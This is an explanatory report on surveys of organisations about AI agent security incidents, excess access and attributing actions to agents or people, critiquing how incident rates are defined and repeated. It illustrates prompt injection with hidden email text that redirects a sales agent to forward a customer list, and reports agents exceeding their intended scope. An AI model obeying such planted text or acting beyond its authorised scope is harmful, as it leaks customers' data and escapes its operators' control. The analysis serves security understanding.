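# Surveys of organisations on AI agent security incidents, excess access and telling agent actions from human ones

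## How the surveys are made and the terms they use

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems, such as reading records, sending messages or changing code, with some independence. Companies have adopted agents quickly. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that by January 2026 two-thirds of the organisations in one survey used them to automate tasks. Since the second half of 2025, software vendors, research firms and at least one news outlet have been surveying managers and security staff about how the use of agents has affected security.

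Three questions recur in the surveys: whether the organisation's agents have caused security incidents, whether the agents have more access than their work requires, and whether the records show if an agent or an employee took a given action. The published share of organisations reporting incidents ranges from 18% to 95%, depending largely on what counts as an incident.

Companies want the answers partly because security concerns hold up their projects. In Okta's *Survey* (2026), a poll of 150 IT and security decision-makers, 69% said that such concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. Companies also answer to auditors and regulators. A hospital that lets an agent read patient files, for example, must still account for who opened which file. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a non-profit membership body that promotes good security practice in cloud computing. In its *More Than Half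 of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 43% of respondents named HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, among the frameworks that most influence how they govern agents. An earlier CSA survey (2026) found that 84% of organisations doubted they could pass a compliance audit of their agents' behaviour or access.

Insurers price cover against cyber losses from the frequency and cost of past claims. AI agents are too new to have much of a claims history, so a credible incident rate would be very useful to insurers.

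### What an agent does inside a company

A firm that leases office equipment might use an AI agent for sales. A salesperson types an instruction to find the customers whose contracts end next month and offer them a renewal. The software passes this instruction to the AI model with a description of the available tools, which here are a search of the customer database and a function that sends email. The model produces text that requests a search. The software runs the search and returns the results to the model, which then drafts an email to the first customer and requests that the software send it. The process repeats for each remaining customer. Depending on the firm's setup, the salesperson either approves every email or sees only a summary at the end.

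An older program could also send renewal notices, but it would follow steps that a programmer had fixed beforehand. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*, a guide for companies that deploy agents, compares agents with both employees and conventional software. Employees work slowly, but they can think a request over and check with a colleague before doing something that isn't their job. Ordinary programs are fast but mostly predictable. An agent interprets new information and chooses among its tools at software speed, and its developers may not have anticipated the choice. If a customer's record mentions an unresolved complaint, the sales agent might then read the complaints file without being told to.

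The surveys do not all define "agent" the same way. *AI Agent Security & Identity*, a SurveyMonkey questionnaire, defines agents as "automated, non-human systems acting on behalf of users or processes", which is broad enough to include a script that emails invoices every night. In Baron's survey, 63% of respondents agreed that different teams in their organisation described agents inconsistently. CSA, presenting its survey for the identity firm Strata, took the numbers of agents people reported as a sign of confusion about what a truly autonomous agent is. Arkose Labs, a vendor of fraud and bot protection, asked a single question about incidents involving either agents a company had deployed itself or agents outsiders had used against it. Most of the other surveys concern agents that companies deployed themselves.

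### Accounts, credentials, permissions and logs

The sales agent needs an account to do anything in the customer database. An account is the entry a system uses to identify a user, which can be a person or a program, and to record the user's permissions. A permission is the right to do one kind of thing to one kind of object, such as reading, editing or deleting customer records, or exporting the whole list. To use the account, the agent presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves who is acting. People mostly use passwords, while programs more often use a key, which is a long string of characters stored in their settings, or a token, which is a similar string that usually expires.

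A service account belongs to software rather than a person, and several programs often share one. A firm in a hurry to get its sales agent running might give it the key to a service account that the invoicing system and the website already use.

Least privilege is the rule that an account gets only the permissions its task needs. For the sales agent, that would mean reading names, email addresses and contract dates, and sending messages from one sales address. If the account can also delete customers or open payment details, the agent has excess access, even if it never does either. Checking the credential does not solve this problem because, as OpenAI points out, a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything the agent might do there.

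An activity log is the record that a system writes as it works, normally with the time, the account, the action and the object. When the sales agent sends its first email, the mail system might log 14:02, the account name, "send", and the customer's address. The AI model and the salesperson's instruction do not appear in that line unless someone designed the log to include them. Attribution means establishing from such records whether an agent or a person took an action, which one, and on whose instruction, so a great deal hangs on which account the agent used. Baron asked respondents how their organisations represented an agent's identity when it acted, and the possible answers give a fair list of the options:

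- a dedicated identity that belongs to that agent alone
- an application or workload identity, which belongs to the program or computing job in which the agent runs
- a shared or generic service account
- the identity of a human user

Respondents could tick more than one answer, since a company may treat its coding agents differently from its sales agents. If a sales agent works under a salesperson's login, the log shows the salesperson's name beside every email, including those the agent sent without the salesperson seeing them.

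An incident in this firm could be the agent emailing one customer's contract terms to another. If a colleague had stopped the message in time, it is less clear whether a respondent would still report an incident, and the questionnaires differ on this.

### How a commissioned survey comes about

Most of the published figures come from surveys commissioned by companies, which often sell a remedy for the problem surveyed. Vendors have a commercial reason to take an interest in security incidents. In *The agent security gap*, a June 2026 poll that the technology news outlet VentureBeat ran itself, 42.1% of organisations that had been through an incident or a near-miss planned to add or replace agent security tools within ninety days, compared with 14.0% of organisations with no incident.

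The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) describes the arrangement more openly than most. Between September 2025 and January 2026 it ran four surveys on agents for four vendors: Strata Identity, whose software manages logins across a company's systems; Zenity, which sells security and governance for agents; Aembit, which sells access management for agents; and Token Security, which sells identity security for them. The methodology paragraphs are nearly identical. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), the press release for the Aembit survey, states that Aembit commissioned and financed the project and "co-developed the questionnaire with CSA research analysts". CSA then ran the survey online, analysed the answers and interpreted them. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) used the same wording for the Token Security survey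 a month later. The vendor therefore helps write the questions but has no stated role in interpreting the answers.

In the same paragraphs, CSA describes the respondents only as IT and security professionals from organisations of various sizes and locations. It does not say how many people it invited, so readers cannot work out the response rate.

Other vendors hire a research agency, an analyst firm or a marketing company. Agencies commonly use online panels, which are pools of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires, and select respondents by job and employer. For the survey behind Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, the agency Opinion Matters questioned chief information and technology officers, vice-presidents of engineering, and heads of platform or API management (an API is the interface through which one program calls another).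 According to IT Brief UK, all worked at banks and other firms with more than 250 employees. Gravitee sells software for managing APIs and agents, so the respondents are also the kind of people who would buy its product. For the survey in Cequence's *Agents Without Guardrails*, the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) required respondents to work at organisations that had at least 1,000 employees and were already deploying or evaluating agents. Arkose Labs worked with TechStudio, which belongs to a marketing company.

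Respondents answer a short series of multiple-choice questions. The survey for *The State of AI Agent Security 2026*, published by NeuralTrust, another agent security vendor, had twelve. The SurveyMonkey form has twenty. It starts with questions on the size of the organisation, the respondent's role and the industry, then covers how many agents are in production, what they can reach and how they log in. The question about incidents is the eighteenth. The last question is whether the organisation uses a dedicated platform for customer identity, and the options name six such products. The form does not name a sponsor.

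Whoever writes a survey's press release has dozens of results to choose from. Baron's report on the Aembit survey opens its key findings with how widely companies use agents. CSA and Aembit took their headline from the second finding, on telling agents and people apart, and issued the release from RSA Conference, a large security trade event in San Francisco. The wording also became less precise. In the body of the report, 68% is the share of organisations "not being able to very clearly distinguish" agent actions from human ones. The word "very" is missing from both the report's executive summary and the press release. Aembit's web page for the report shows the figure above the words "Organizations can't clearly tell who did what". The headline of ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* changed the organisations to workers, though the article itself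 referred to organisations.

Headlines about a single report can also differ so much that someone who reads only the headlines could easily think they describe two surveys. Cequence's announcement of the EMA survey led with the finding that more leaders were confident their agents had no excess access than enforced least privilege. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covered the same report but led with agents that had gone beyond their intended task.

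These surveys take months to produce. CSA finished collecting answers for Zenity in November 2025 and announced the results on 16 April 2026, so figures published that spring described the previous autumn. The delay matters more for agents than for most business software because the number of agents in use can grow quickly. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers a later Gravitee survey, in which 16% of organisations ran more than 150 agents, up from 7% in April of the same year.

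### The main surveys

The table below lists the surveys behind most of the public figures, in rough order of date. Two come from vendors not yet mentioned: AvePoint, which sells data management and governance software, and Trellix, a security company. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* covers more than agents but has by far the largest sample.

| Sponsor | Fielded by | Dates | Respondents |
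|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | – | August to September 2025 | 160 security and data chiefs and other security leaders, worldwide |
| Strata Identity | Cloud Security Alliance | September and October 2025 | 285 IT and security professionals |
| Zenity | Cloud Security Alliance | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals |
| Darktrace | AimPoint Group | October to November 2025 | 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries |
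| Gravitee | Opinion Matters | December 2025 | 750 senior technology executives (500 US, 250 UK) |
| Aembit | Cloud Security Alliance | January 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals |
| Token Security | Cloud Security Alliance | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals |
| Okta | AlphaSights | January 2026 | 150 IT and security decision-makers |
| Arkose Labs | TechStudio | February 2026 | 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI at large organisations |
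| None named | VentureBeat | June 2026 | 107 managers, executives and staff at firms with more than 100 employees |
| AvePoint | – | Published June 2026 | 750 |
| Cequence | Enterprise Management Associates | Published August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders at firms with 1,000 or more employees |
| Trellix | – | Published October 2026 | 600 security chiefs |
| Gravitee | – | Reported by DIGIT, November 2026 | 900 senior technology leaders in the UK and US |

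Gravitee's name is attached to more than one survey sample. One sample had 750 executives in December 2025 and another had 900 the following November, while VentureBeat gives a sample of 919 executives and practitioners for Gravitee's *State of AI Agent Security 2026*. The results also differ, so a figure from "the Gravitee survey" is hard to interpret without a date and a sample size.

New surveys keep appearing. In October 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported on a survey of how many organisations let agents act without human sign-off. A month later, *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered one on how agents log in to company systems.

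VentureBeat is the only publisher in the table that does not sell security, identity or management software. Half of the fourteen samples contain 300 people or fewer, small enough for a few respondents to change a result. For example, Mascellino reports that 3.5% of organisations most often first heard of an agent's out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner, which is seven of 202 respondents.

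Press releases give percentages "of organisations", but in each case one person answered for the organisation, and that person's job affects what they are likely to know. At an office-equipment firm, for example, the head of sales might remember that an agent sent an email to the wrong customer but not know which account the agent used. A security engineer could quickly look up the account but might never have heard about the email.

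## What the surveys count as an AI agent security incident

The surveys use the word "incident" for at least five kinds of event:

- a confirmed incident, which the organisation investigated and found to have breached security
- a suspected incident, which someone believes may have breached security, without any finding
- a near-miss, which someone caught before it did harm
- a scope violation, in which an agent does something beyond what its owners intended or authorised
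- an incident linked to an agent, in which an agent played some part, perhaps only as an attacker's tool or target

One event can fall into several of these categories. If the sales agent at the office-equipment firm emails one customer's contract terms to another, it has already committed a scope violation. The event becomes a suspected incident when a colleague notices something odd, and a confirmed incident if the firm checks the mail log and finds that the wrong customer received the terms. Respondents who are asked only whether their organisation has had "an AI agent security incident" must each decide which of these to count.

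### Four hard cases

Respondents would disagree more about whether other events at the same firm count as incidents. Suppose the agent opens the customer's complaints file while preparing a renewal offer. Its account has permission to open the file, but the offer requires only a name, an email address and contract dates.

On another day, a salesperson wants the agent to delete some old draft emails but types an instruction to delete the customers instead. The agent removes forty customers from the database.

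Later, an email arrives from outside with a line of white text on a white background. The line is an instruction for any AI model that reads it to forward the customer list to a certain address, and the agent does so. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the salesperson's instruction and the email as one text, and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey.

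Finally, a criminal finds the agent's key in a file that a programmer left on a public website, and uses the key to download the customer list without involving the AI model.

| Event | Confirmed incident | Near-miss | Scope violation | Linked to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a file it may open but does not need | Usually not | No | Disputed | Only if the firm treats it as an incident |
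| Agent deletes customers on a mistaken instruction | Disputed | If someone stops the deletion | No | Yes |
| Hidden text in an email redirects the agent | Yes, once the firm finds out | If someone stops the message | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal uses the agent's stolen key | Yes, once the firm finds out | If the firm blocks the key in time | No | Yes |

Any of these can be a suspected incident until somebody investigates, so the table leaves that notion out.

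Opening the complaints file is a scope violation if the test is what the firm intended, but not if the test is what it authorised, because the account had permission. Both tests appear in the surveys. CSA, in its survey for Zenity, reported on agents that exceed their "intended permissions". According to TechInformed, EMA's survey for Cequence asked about action outside an agent's "intended scope or authorized access". The setting also matters, because in a hospital, opening a patient's file without a reason can itself be a privacy breach.

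The deleted customer records are a loss, and information security traditionally includes keeping data available as well as secret. But there was no attacker, and the agent did what the salesperson typed. Many firms would call this human error, and the security chief might never hear of it. Damage without an attacker is common enough to affect the surveys' incident rates. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the data security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases of it.

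The stolen key led to a serious breach, but the agent did nothing wrong. Strictly, the theft counts only if the survey asks about incidents "related" or "linked" to agents. A respondent might still include it under a narrower question, because the customer database would log the download under the agent's account name.

### Confirmed incidents and near-misses

VentureBeat's survey had the clearest question and the lowest published rate. VentureBeat asked whether organisations had experienced an agent security incident, and offered separate answers for a confirmed breach and "a near-miss caught before harm". Of the 107 respondents, 18% reported a confirmed incident, 36% reported a near-miss and 42% reported nothing. The remaining few either ran no agents in production or did not track such events.

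VentureBeat added the first two figures together to get its headline figure of 54%, which is slightly too high because both had been rounded. Several other percentages in the report make sense only if 57 of the 107 organisations, or 53.3%, had an incident or a near-miss. The difference matters mainly because VentureBeat ran a follow-up survey in August, and *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain…* puts the share at 53%. Someone comparing the headlines might see a small improvement over the summer, although the rate had not moved.

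VentureBeat interprets the large number of near-misses as a sign that companies are catching problems "close to the edge". The numbers also support a more optimistic interpretation, since twice as many organisations caught a problem in time as had a confirmed incident. Choosing between the two is hard without knowing what respondents counted as a near-miss. If the office-equipment firm's mail filter removes an email with hidden instructions before the agent can read it, one security manager might report a near-miss, while another might consider it routine filtering.

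"Confirmed" incidents are also less certain than the word suggests, because VentureBeat relied on respondents' own judgement of what was confirmed. An organisation can be sure that data leaked without being sure that an agent leaked it. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports that only 26% of the leaders in the Arkose Labs survey were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Investigators may also have trouble deciding what the agent should have done. In an article on agent governance, the Cloud Security Alliance notes that security teams may have to ask whether an agent is behaving incorrectly.

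Even so, NeuralTrust's survey, which used a demanding definition, found a rate similar to VentureBeat's. One in five organisations reported at least one agent-related "breach", mostly from prompt injection or data exposure. "Breach" is a stronger word than "incident" and usually means that someone reached data or systems they should not have. NeuralTrust collected its answers about nine months before VentureBeat did, when fewer companies had agents in production, so the similarity may be partly luck.

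### Suspected incidents

The best-known figure in this field comes from a press release by Gravitee (2026), which announced that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or data privacy incident in the previous twelve months. The release does not separate experienced incidents from suspected ones, so a bank whose agent sent account details to a stranger counts the same as a bank that only suspects an incident. The figure also includes privacy incidents, which need not involve a breach of security. For example, an agent might use customers' data for a purpose they never agreed to.

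Gravitee had two separate samples, one of 919 and one of 750 executives, and the 88% more likely comes from the executives. Gravitee's release lists the figure among the findings of its "new research of 750 CTOs and tech VPs". Shadow AI Watch, a website that follows the unapproved use of AI, gives the 88% as the headline finding without specifying the sample.

Gravitee's later survey gives some idea of how much suspected incidents raised the earlier figure. According to DIGIT, 52% of the 900 technology leaders in that survey had experienced an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year, 36 points lower than before. A real drop that large would be surprising, because agents were spreading quickly and the share of technology leaders who called their organisations very prepared for an agent incident fell from 47% in April to 29%. The new figure more likely leaves out organisations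 that only suspected an incident, as DIGIT's wording suggests. However, Gravitee questioned different people each time, so suspected incidents may not explain the whole gap.

Surveys that include suspected incidents do not always produce a rate near 90%. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* covers an October 2026 survey by Salt Security, an API security vendor, in which 49.8% of respondents reported or suspected unauthorised operations by their agents. Like Gravitee's wording, Salt's includes suspicions, but it covers a narrower range of events. An agent that leaked data while carrying out an authorised task would count in Gravitee's survey but probably not in Salt's.

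### Scope violations

EMA found that agents had acted out of scope at 65% of the organisations it surveyed. Mascellino reports that this total comprises 29% with measurable impact on the organisation and 35.6% with a near-miss. TechInformed adds that just over a third knew of no such action and 1% were unsure.

These four answers account for all the respondents, but none of them fits an out-of-scope action that did no harm and that nobody stopped, such as reading the complaints file. A respondent who knew about such an action would have had to call it a near-miss, although nobody caught it, or answer that nothing had happened. EMA also included organisations that were still evaluating agents. An agent on trial with a few test records has had little opportunity to go wrong, so the rate among companies that use agents daily may be higher than 65%.

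According to the Cloud Security Alliance's press release on its survey for Zenity, 53% of organisations "have had AI agents exceed their intended permissions", and only 8% said their agents never do so. The release does not account for the remaining 39%.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a summary of the same survey, describes the 53% as organisations whose agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes". Respondents apparently chose from a scale of frequency, and CSA combined two of the middle answers. The missing 39% might have answered "rarely", "often" or "don't know". The headline of "more than half" is about right if most of them did not know, but too low if most chose "rarely" or "often", because nearly all the organisations would then have seen a violation.

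Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, chose the higher reading, describing scope violations in the press release as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". That figure seems to come from subtracting the 8% who answered "never" from 100%. The published results don't support "routine", since the largest group in them answered "occasionally or sometimes". Not everyone who avoided answering "never" knows of a violation, either. In the same survey, 44% had low or no confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to agents, and a careful person in that position would hesitate to claim that agents never exceed their permissions. *Enterprise AI Security Starts With AI Agents*, Zenity's page for the report it sponsored, is more accurate and states only that 8% answered "never".

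An agent reported to "exceed intended permissions" has usually stayed within its actual permissions, because a database normally refuses any action an account has no permission for. The fault in such cases is that the account had more access than intended.

### Incidents that involve an agent

Most of the remaining surveys asked about incidents that "involve" an agent or are "related" to one, without requiring that the agent did anything wrong. In CSA's survey for Zenity, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, while 53% had agents that occasionally or sometimes exceeded their permissions. Some respondents must therefore have seen agents exceed their permissions without regarding it as a security incident.

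In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 65% of organisations reported an incident. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the summary of that survey, calls these "AI agent-related incidents". Token Security's account of a webinar about the results describes them more broadly, as involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow". A workflow can be a fixed series of steps with no AI model, so if the questionnaire used this wording, some of the 65% may have reported incidents that involved only ordinary automation.

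Two other surveys with similar wording produced much higher figures. *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* (Kelly, 2026) reports on a poll of cybersecurity leaders by ServiceNow, which sells software for managing company workflows. The poll found that 88% of UK firms had experienced an agent-related security incident in the past year. AvePoint's figure was 88.4%. Both figures are close to Gravitee's 88%, although Gravitee's includes suspected incidents. The similarity is a coincidence, but it has probably helped all three figures seem well established.

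The highest rate comes from Trellix's survey of security chiefs, 95% of whom had dealt with an incident linked to an AI agent or another autonomous system. "Linked" would cover all of the hard cases except perhaps the unnecessary reading of a file, and "another autonomous system" broadens the definition further. But when Trellix asked what share of insider incidents such systems accounted for, the average was 28%.

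An insider incident is one that starts with somebody who has legitimate access, traditionally an employee or a contractor. The two Trellix figures are compatible because an organisation belongs to the 95% after a single linked incident, however many others it has had. Suppose that each insider incident has a 28% chance of being linked to an autonomous system, independently of the others. The chance that a firm with *n* insider incidents has had at least one linked incident is then

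1 − 0.72ⁿ

This comes to 28% for a firm with one insider incident, 48% with two, 81% with five and 95% with nine. These figures are only an illustration, because incidents at a real firm are not independent and the average of 28% hides differences between firms. But they show that a large company could easily report a linked incident even if people caused most of its incidents.

Most of Trellix's respondents (78%) already define agents as insiders, so for them almost anything that goes wrong with an agent is an insider incident. A company that adopts this definition could record more insider incidents even if its agents behave as before.

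The share of organisations reporting at least one incident in the past year depends on how much they use agents. In VentureBeat's June survey, 49% of companies with 101 to 1,000 employees had an incident or near-miss, compared with 63% of larger ones. Larger companies probably run more agents, so their higher rate does not mean that each agent is more dangerous. None of the surveys publishes the number of incidents per agent.

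### What the incidents led to

The most alarming figures on consequences are in the press release for the Token Security survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). In the survey, 61% of respondents reported data exposure from agent-related incidents, 43% reported operational disruption and 35% reported financial losses. These percentages add up to 139%, so respondents could choose more than one consequence.

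It is unclear from the release whether the percentages are shares of all respondents or only of the 65% that had an incident. The Paypers, a payments news site, takes them as shares of the organisations with incidents. This is more plausible, because the other reading would mean that 61 of every 65 organisations with an incident had data exposed. If The Paypers is right, about 40% of all respondents had data exposed, 28% had operations disrupted and 23% lost money.

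CSA also reports that no respondent experienced "zero material business impact". This would mean that all of the around 270 organisations in the sample that had an incident suffered some material impact. In EMA's survey, by contrast, more than half of the organisations with an out-of-scope action had caught the problem before it did material harm.

The zero probably arose because the Token Security questionnaire did not offer "no material impact" as an answer, but this is a guess, since the release does not list the options. If the option was missing, the zero is not evidence about how serious the incidents were. If it was offered, respondents may have counted only events that had already hurt them as incidents, or treated any data exposure as material. Someone with a broad idea of exposure could report it because an agent had read a file it did not need.

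EMA's 29% with measurable impact is the more conservative figure. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, that impact could be data exposure, operational disruption, financial consequences or reputational damage. These are similar to the consequences in the Token Security survey. But if every organisation with an incident in that survey suffered a material impact, the rate of material impact was 65%, more than twice EMA's.

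The surveys also differ on how quickly organisations can deal with an incident. In CSA's survey for Zenity, 58% said detection and response take five hours or longer. Mascellino reports that 32.2% of EMA's respondents could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, and that another 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Only 36% in the ServiceNow poll said they could contain an incident in under 24 hours. The kind of event may account for much of this difference, since stopping an agent that has opened the wrong folder takes less time than tracing a stolen customer list.

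DIGIT reports that 58% of organisations in Gravitee's later survey had revoked an agent's access during a security incident, although only 52% had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. The first figure may be higher because the two questions covered different periods, or because some firms cut off an agent as a precaution during an attack that didn't involve it. Only 25% held a particular person accountable afterwards, and 17% changed nothing.

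### How much of the spread the definitions explain

Arranged by size, the published rates climb roughly in step with the breadth of the definition.

| What respondents reported | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed agent security incident | VentureBeat, June 2026 | 18% |
| Agent-related breach | NeuralTrust | 1 in 5 |
| Out-of-scope action with measurable impact | EMA for Cequence | 29% |
| Security incident involving an agent | Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 47% |
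| Unauthorised operations, reported or suspected | Salt Security | 49.8% |
| Agent-related security or privacy incident | Gravitee, November 2026 | 52% |
| Agents "occasionally or sometimes" exceed intended permissions | Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 53% |
| Confirmed incident or near-miss | VentureBeat, June 2026 | 54% |
| Out-of-scope action, including near-misses | EMA for Cequence | 65% |
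| Agent-related incident | Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 65% |
| Agent-related security or privacy incident, experienced or suspected | Gravitee, December 2025 | 88% |
| Agent-related security incident, UK firms | ServiceNow | 88% |
| Agent-related incident | AvePoint | 88.4% |
| Incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system | Trellix | 95% |

The best evidence that definitions matter comes from comparisons within a single survey, where the respondents are the same. Including near-misses raised the incident rate from 18% to 54% in VentureBeat's survey and from 29% to 65% in EMA's. Both increases are 36 points, almost half of the 77-point range across all the figures (18% to 95%).

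Surveys with similar definitions and similar respondents can also agree. EMA surveyed only organisations with at least 1,000 employees and found that 65% had experienced either an impact or a near-miss. The comparable figure for companies with more than 1,000 employees in VentureBeat's survey is 63%. This agreement is encouraging, although the VentureBeat group contains only about 35 companies and an out-of-scope action is not quite the same as a security incident.

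Differences in definition explain only part of the variation in rates. Five surveys in the table asked about incidents or breaches that involved or were related to an agent, and had respondents from more than one country or didn't specify a country. Their published wording doesn't mention suspicions or near-misses. Their rates were 20%, 47%, 52%, 65% and 88.4%. NeuralTrust's "breach" is narrower than AvePoint's "incident", but this can hardly account for a gap of 68 points. The two CSA surveys came within a few months of each other and had nearly the same wording, but their rates still differ by 18 points.

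Timing does not explain the gap either. NeuralTrust ran the earliest of these surveys and found the lowest rate, which would fit a rapid increase in incidents. But Gravitee's 52% is the most recent figure and is far below the one AvePoint published in June, and VentureBeat found no change between June and August. The differences must come largely from who answered and from details of the questionnaires that the published wording does not reveal.

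### How the figures change when others repeat them

Few people read these surveys in full, and the versions they do see tend to omit the qualifications. Gravitee omitted its own in another release in March 2026, which said that more than 80% of firms in all major industries were "reporting AI-related security breaches and data leaks". Gravitee dropped the word "suspected" from the opening, and a bullet point below it described the incidents as "caused by autonomous systems", although the original finding described them only as related to agents.

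That spring, VentureBeat repeated the 88% in an article about its own research, again without "suspected", and attributed it to Gravitee's sample of 919. Claw Times, a site that covers AI agents, then put the 88% at the top of a list of "headline figures from VentureBeat". NoCode.tech makes the opposite mistake and presents three VentureBeat figures, the 18%, the 36% and the 54%, as the headline finding of Gravitee's report.

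*Your Agents Are Already Out of Bounds* credits the 88% to a third company, Akeyless, a vendor that manages passwords and keys. One row in the paper's table of Akeyless findings gives 88% with "confirmed or suspected" incidents, the same number and wording as Gravitee's. A reader who finds the figure under three names could reasonably conclude that three surveys had confirmed it.

VentureBeat's 54% figure includes near-misses, but its headline announced that 54% of enterprises "have already had an AI agent incident" and only the text below mentioned near-misses. A vendor's blog post, Anaya (2026), *54% of Enterprises Have Had an AI Agent Incident*, also leaves them out of the title and includes them in the opening sentence. *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026) describes the 54% correctly in one bullet point, but in the next it calls the 63% for larger companies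 an "incident rate". Anyone who relies on the headlines will believe that 54% of enterprises have had an incident, three times the 18% that reported a confirmed one.

A CSA research note later described the 47% from CSA's survey for Zenity as confirmed incidents, although neither the press release nor the survey summary uses that term. The added word makes a broad measure look strict and comparable with VentureBeat's 18%. Claw Times narrowed the 65% from the Token Security survey when it reported, in a second article, that 65% of organisations had experienced an incident "caused by AI agents". That wording would exclude an incident caused by a criminal with a stolen key.

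Nearly all these changes make incidents seem more frequent or more certain, but a mistake about EMA's survey makes them seem less frequent. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* gives the 29% with measurable impact as a share of the 65% whose agents had acted out of scope. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* makes the same mistake with the 36% as well. Since 29 and 36 add up to 65, both must be shares of all respondents. If IT Brew were right, only 19% of organisations would have suffered a measurable impact, rather than 29%.

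## Access beyond what an agent needs

An agent has excess access when a company grants it permissions that its task does not need, whether or not it uses them. The sales agent at the office-equipment firm has excess access as soon as the firm gives it a key that can delete customer records.

A scope violation is something an agent does, and an agent can have excess access without committing one. The sales agent, for example, might never use its right to delete customers. Even with only the permissions it needs, it could still email a customer an unapproved discount, because sending email is part of its job. Rates of scope violations, such as the 53% that the Cloud Security Alliance reported from its survey for Zenity, therefore do not show how many companies grant too much access.

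Excess access is, in principle, easier to measure than scope violations. Somebody has to notice a scope violation, whereas an administrator can export a list of an account's permissions and compare it with what the task requires. The difficulty is that people may disagree about what the task requires. A sales manager might want the agent to read a customer's complaints before offering a renewal, while a security engineer might think that unnecessary.

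### How agents come to have too much access

Many agents get their access from the employee who sets them up. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, describes agents that employees build inside project trackers, customer databases and automation tools. Some platforms give such an agent its own account, but often it works through the employee's API key or OAuth grant. An OAuth grant is the permission a person gives by clicking "allow" when one program asks to use data in another. An agent that a sales manager builds this way can reach everything the manager can, and may keep that access after the manager moves to a different job.

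A shared service account needs the combined permissions of every program that uses it. At the office-equipment firm, the invoicing system has to access payment details and the website has to create and delete customer entries, so their shared account can do both. Once the sales agent uses the account, it can do both too. In the survey by Baron (2026), 43% of respondents said that agents in their organisation used shared or generic service accounts. Setting up something better takes work, and 27% estimated that they need four days or more to build and maintain a typical agent's login. Baron suggests that companies use shared accounts and inherited permissions as a practical shortcut.

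Open-ended tasks also encourage broad access. An agent told to "sort out" the customers whose contracts end next month might need invoices, delivery records or complaints, depending on what it finds. The firm can start with narrow permissions and extend them each time the agent gets stuck, or grant everything at once and avoid the interruptions. The person choosing is often not a specialist. According to Opsin Labs, which studies agents in companies' live systems, employees without an engineering background build 67% of these agents.

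Finally, agents can keep their access after their work ends. Mascellino reports that organisations in EMA's survey for Cequence had paused indefinitely or discontinued 30% of their agent pilots, and that many of these pilots had kept their credentials and access. Security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of the stalled pilots. SecureWorld infers that the agents companies stopped for security reasons are also the most likely to have kept working credentials. That is possible, but the figures show only why pilots were stopped, and a company worried enough to stop a pilot might also be more careful to revoke its credentials.

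Attackers can exploit old access grants. In the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, which Markovic mentions, attackers stole OAuth tokens that customers had granted to an AI chat tool and used them to take data from hundreds of companies. The tool may have needed that access while customers were using it, but OAuth grants stay in place until someone revokes them, often long after an employee has stopped using the tool.

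### What respondents said about their agents' access

In Baron's survey, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require (53% chose "somewhat agree" and 21% "strongly agree"). Just over half (52%) said agents at least sometimes inherit access originally meant for a human or another system, with 33% answering "sometimes" and 19% "often". Another 29% answered "rarely or never", and 19% were unsure.

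The survey also asked how organisations typically determine an agent's access. Only 18% said they based it on the agent's own permissions. The most common answers were predefined rules or automation logic (25%) and the permissions of the person making the request (23%). A further 11% relied on a shared account, 4% did not explicitly limit access, and 16% did not know. These answers don't show how many organisations grant too much access, because predefined rules can be narrow and an agent with its own permissions may still have the wrong ones.

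The 74% who agreed were responding to a general statement about agents, not reporting what permissions agents had at their own organisation. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "often" and "necessary" meant, and a security engineer could agree after reading about other companies' agents. In the same survey, 18% said their organisation used no agents. If these people answered the question, they could only have been giving an opinion about agents elsewhere.

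Other answers in the survey show that the 74% is only loosely related to respondents' own systems. 57% of respondents were moderately or very confident that agents had clearly defined identities and appropriate access. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% gave both answers, because the two figures add up to 131%. When respondents described their biggest concern in their own words, excess permissions came up most often, but in only 24% of the responses.

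Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) gives the share of organisations whose agents can write to certain systems: 53% for collaboration tools, 40% for email, 25% for code repositories and 8% for identity providers, the systems that manage a company's logins. Answers about particular permissions are easier to check, because an administrator could verify them in the settings. These figures do not show excess access by themselves, since a sales agent needs to send email. Write access to identity providers deserves more attention, because an agent that has it might be able to create accounts or give itself new permissions.

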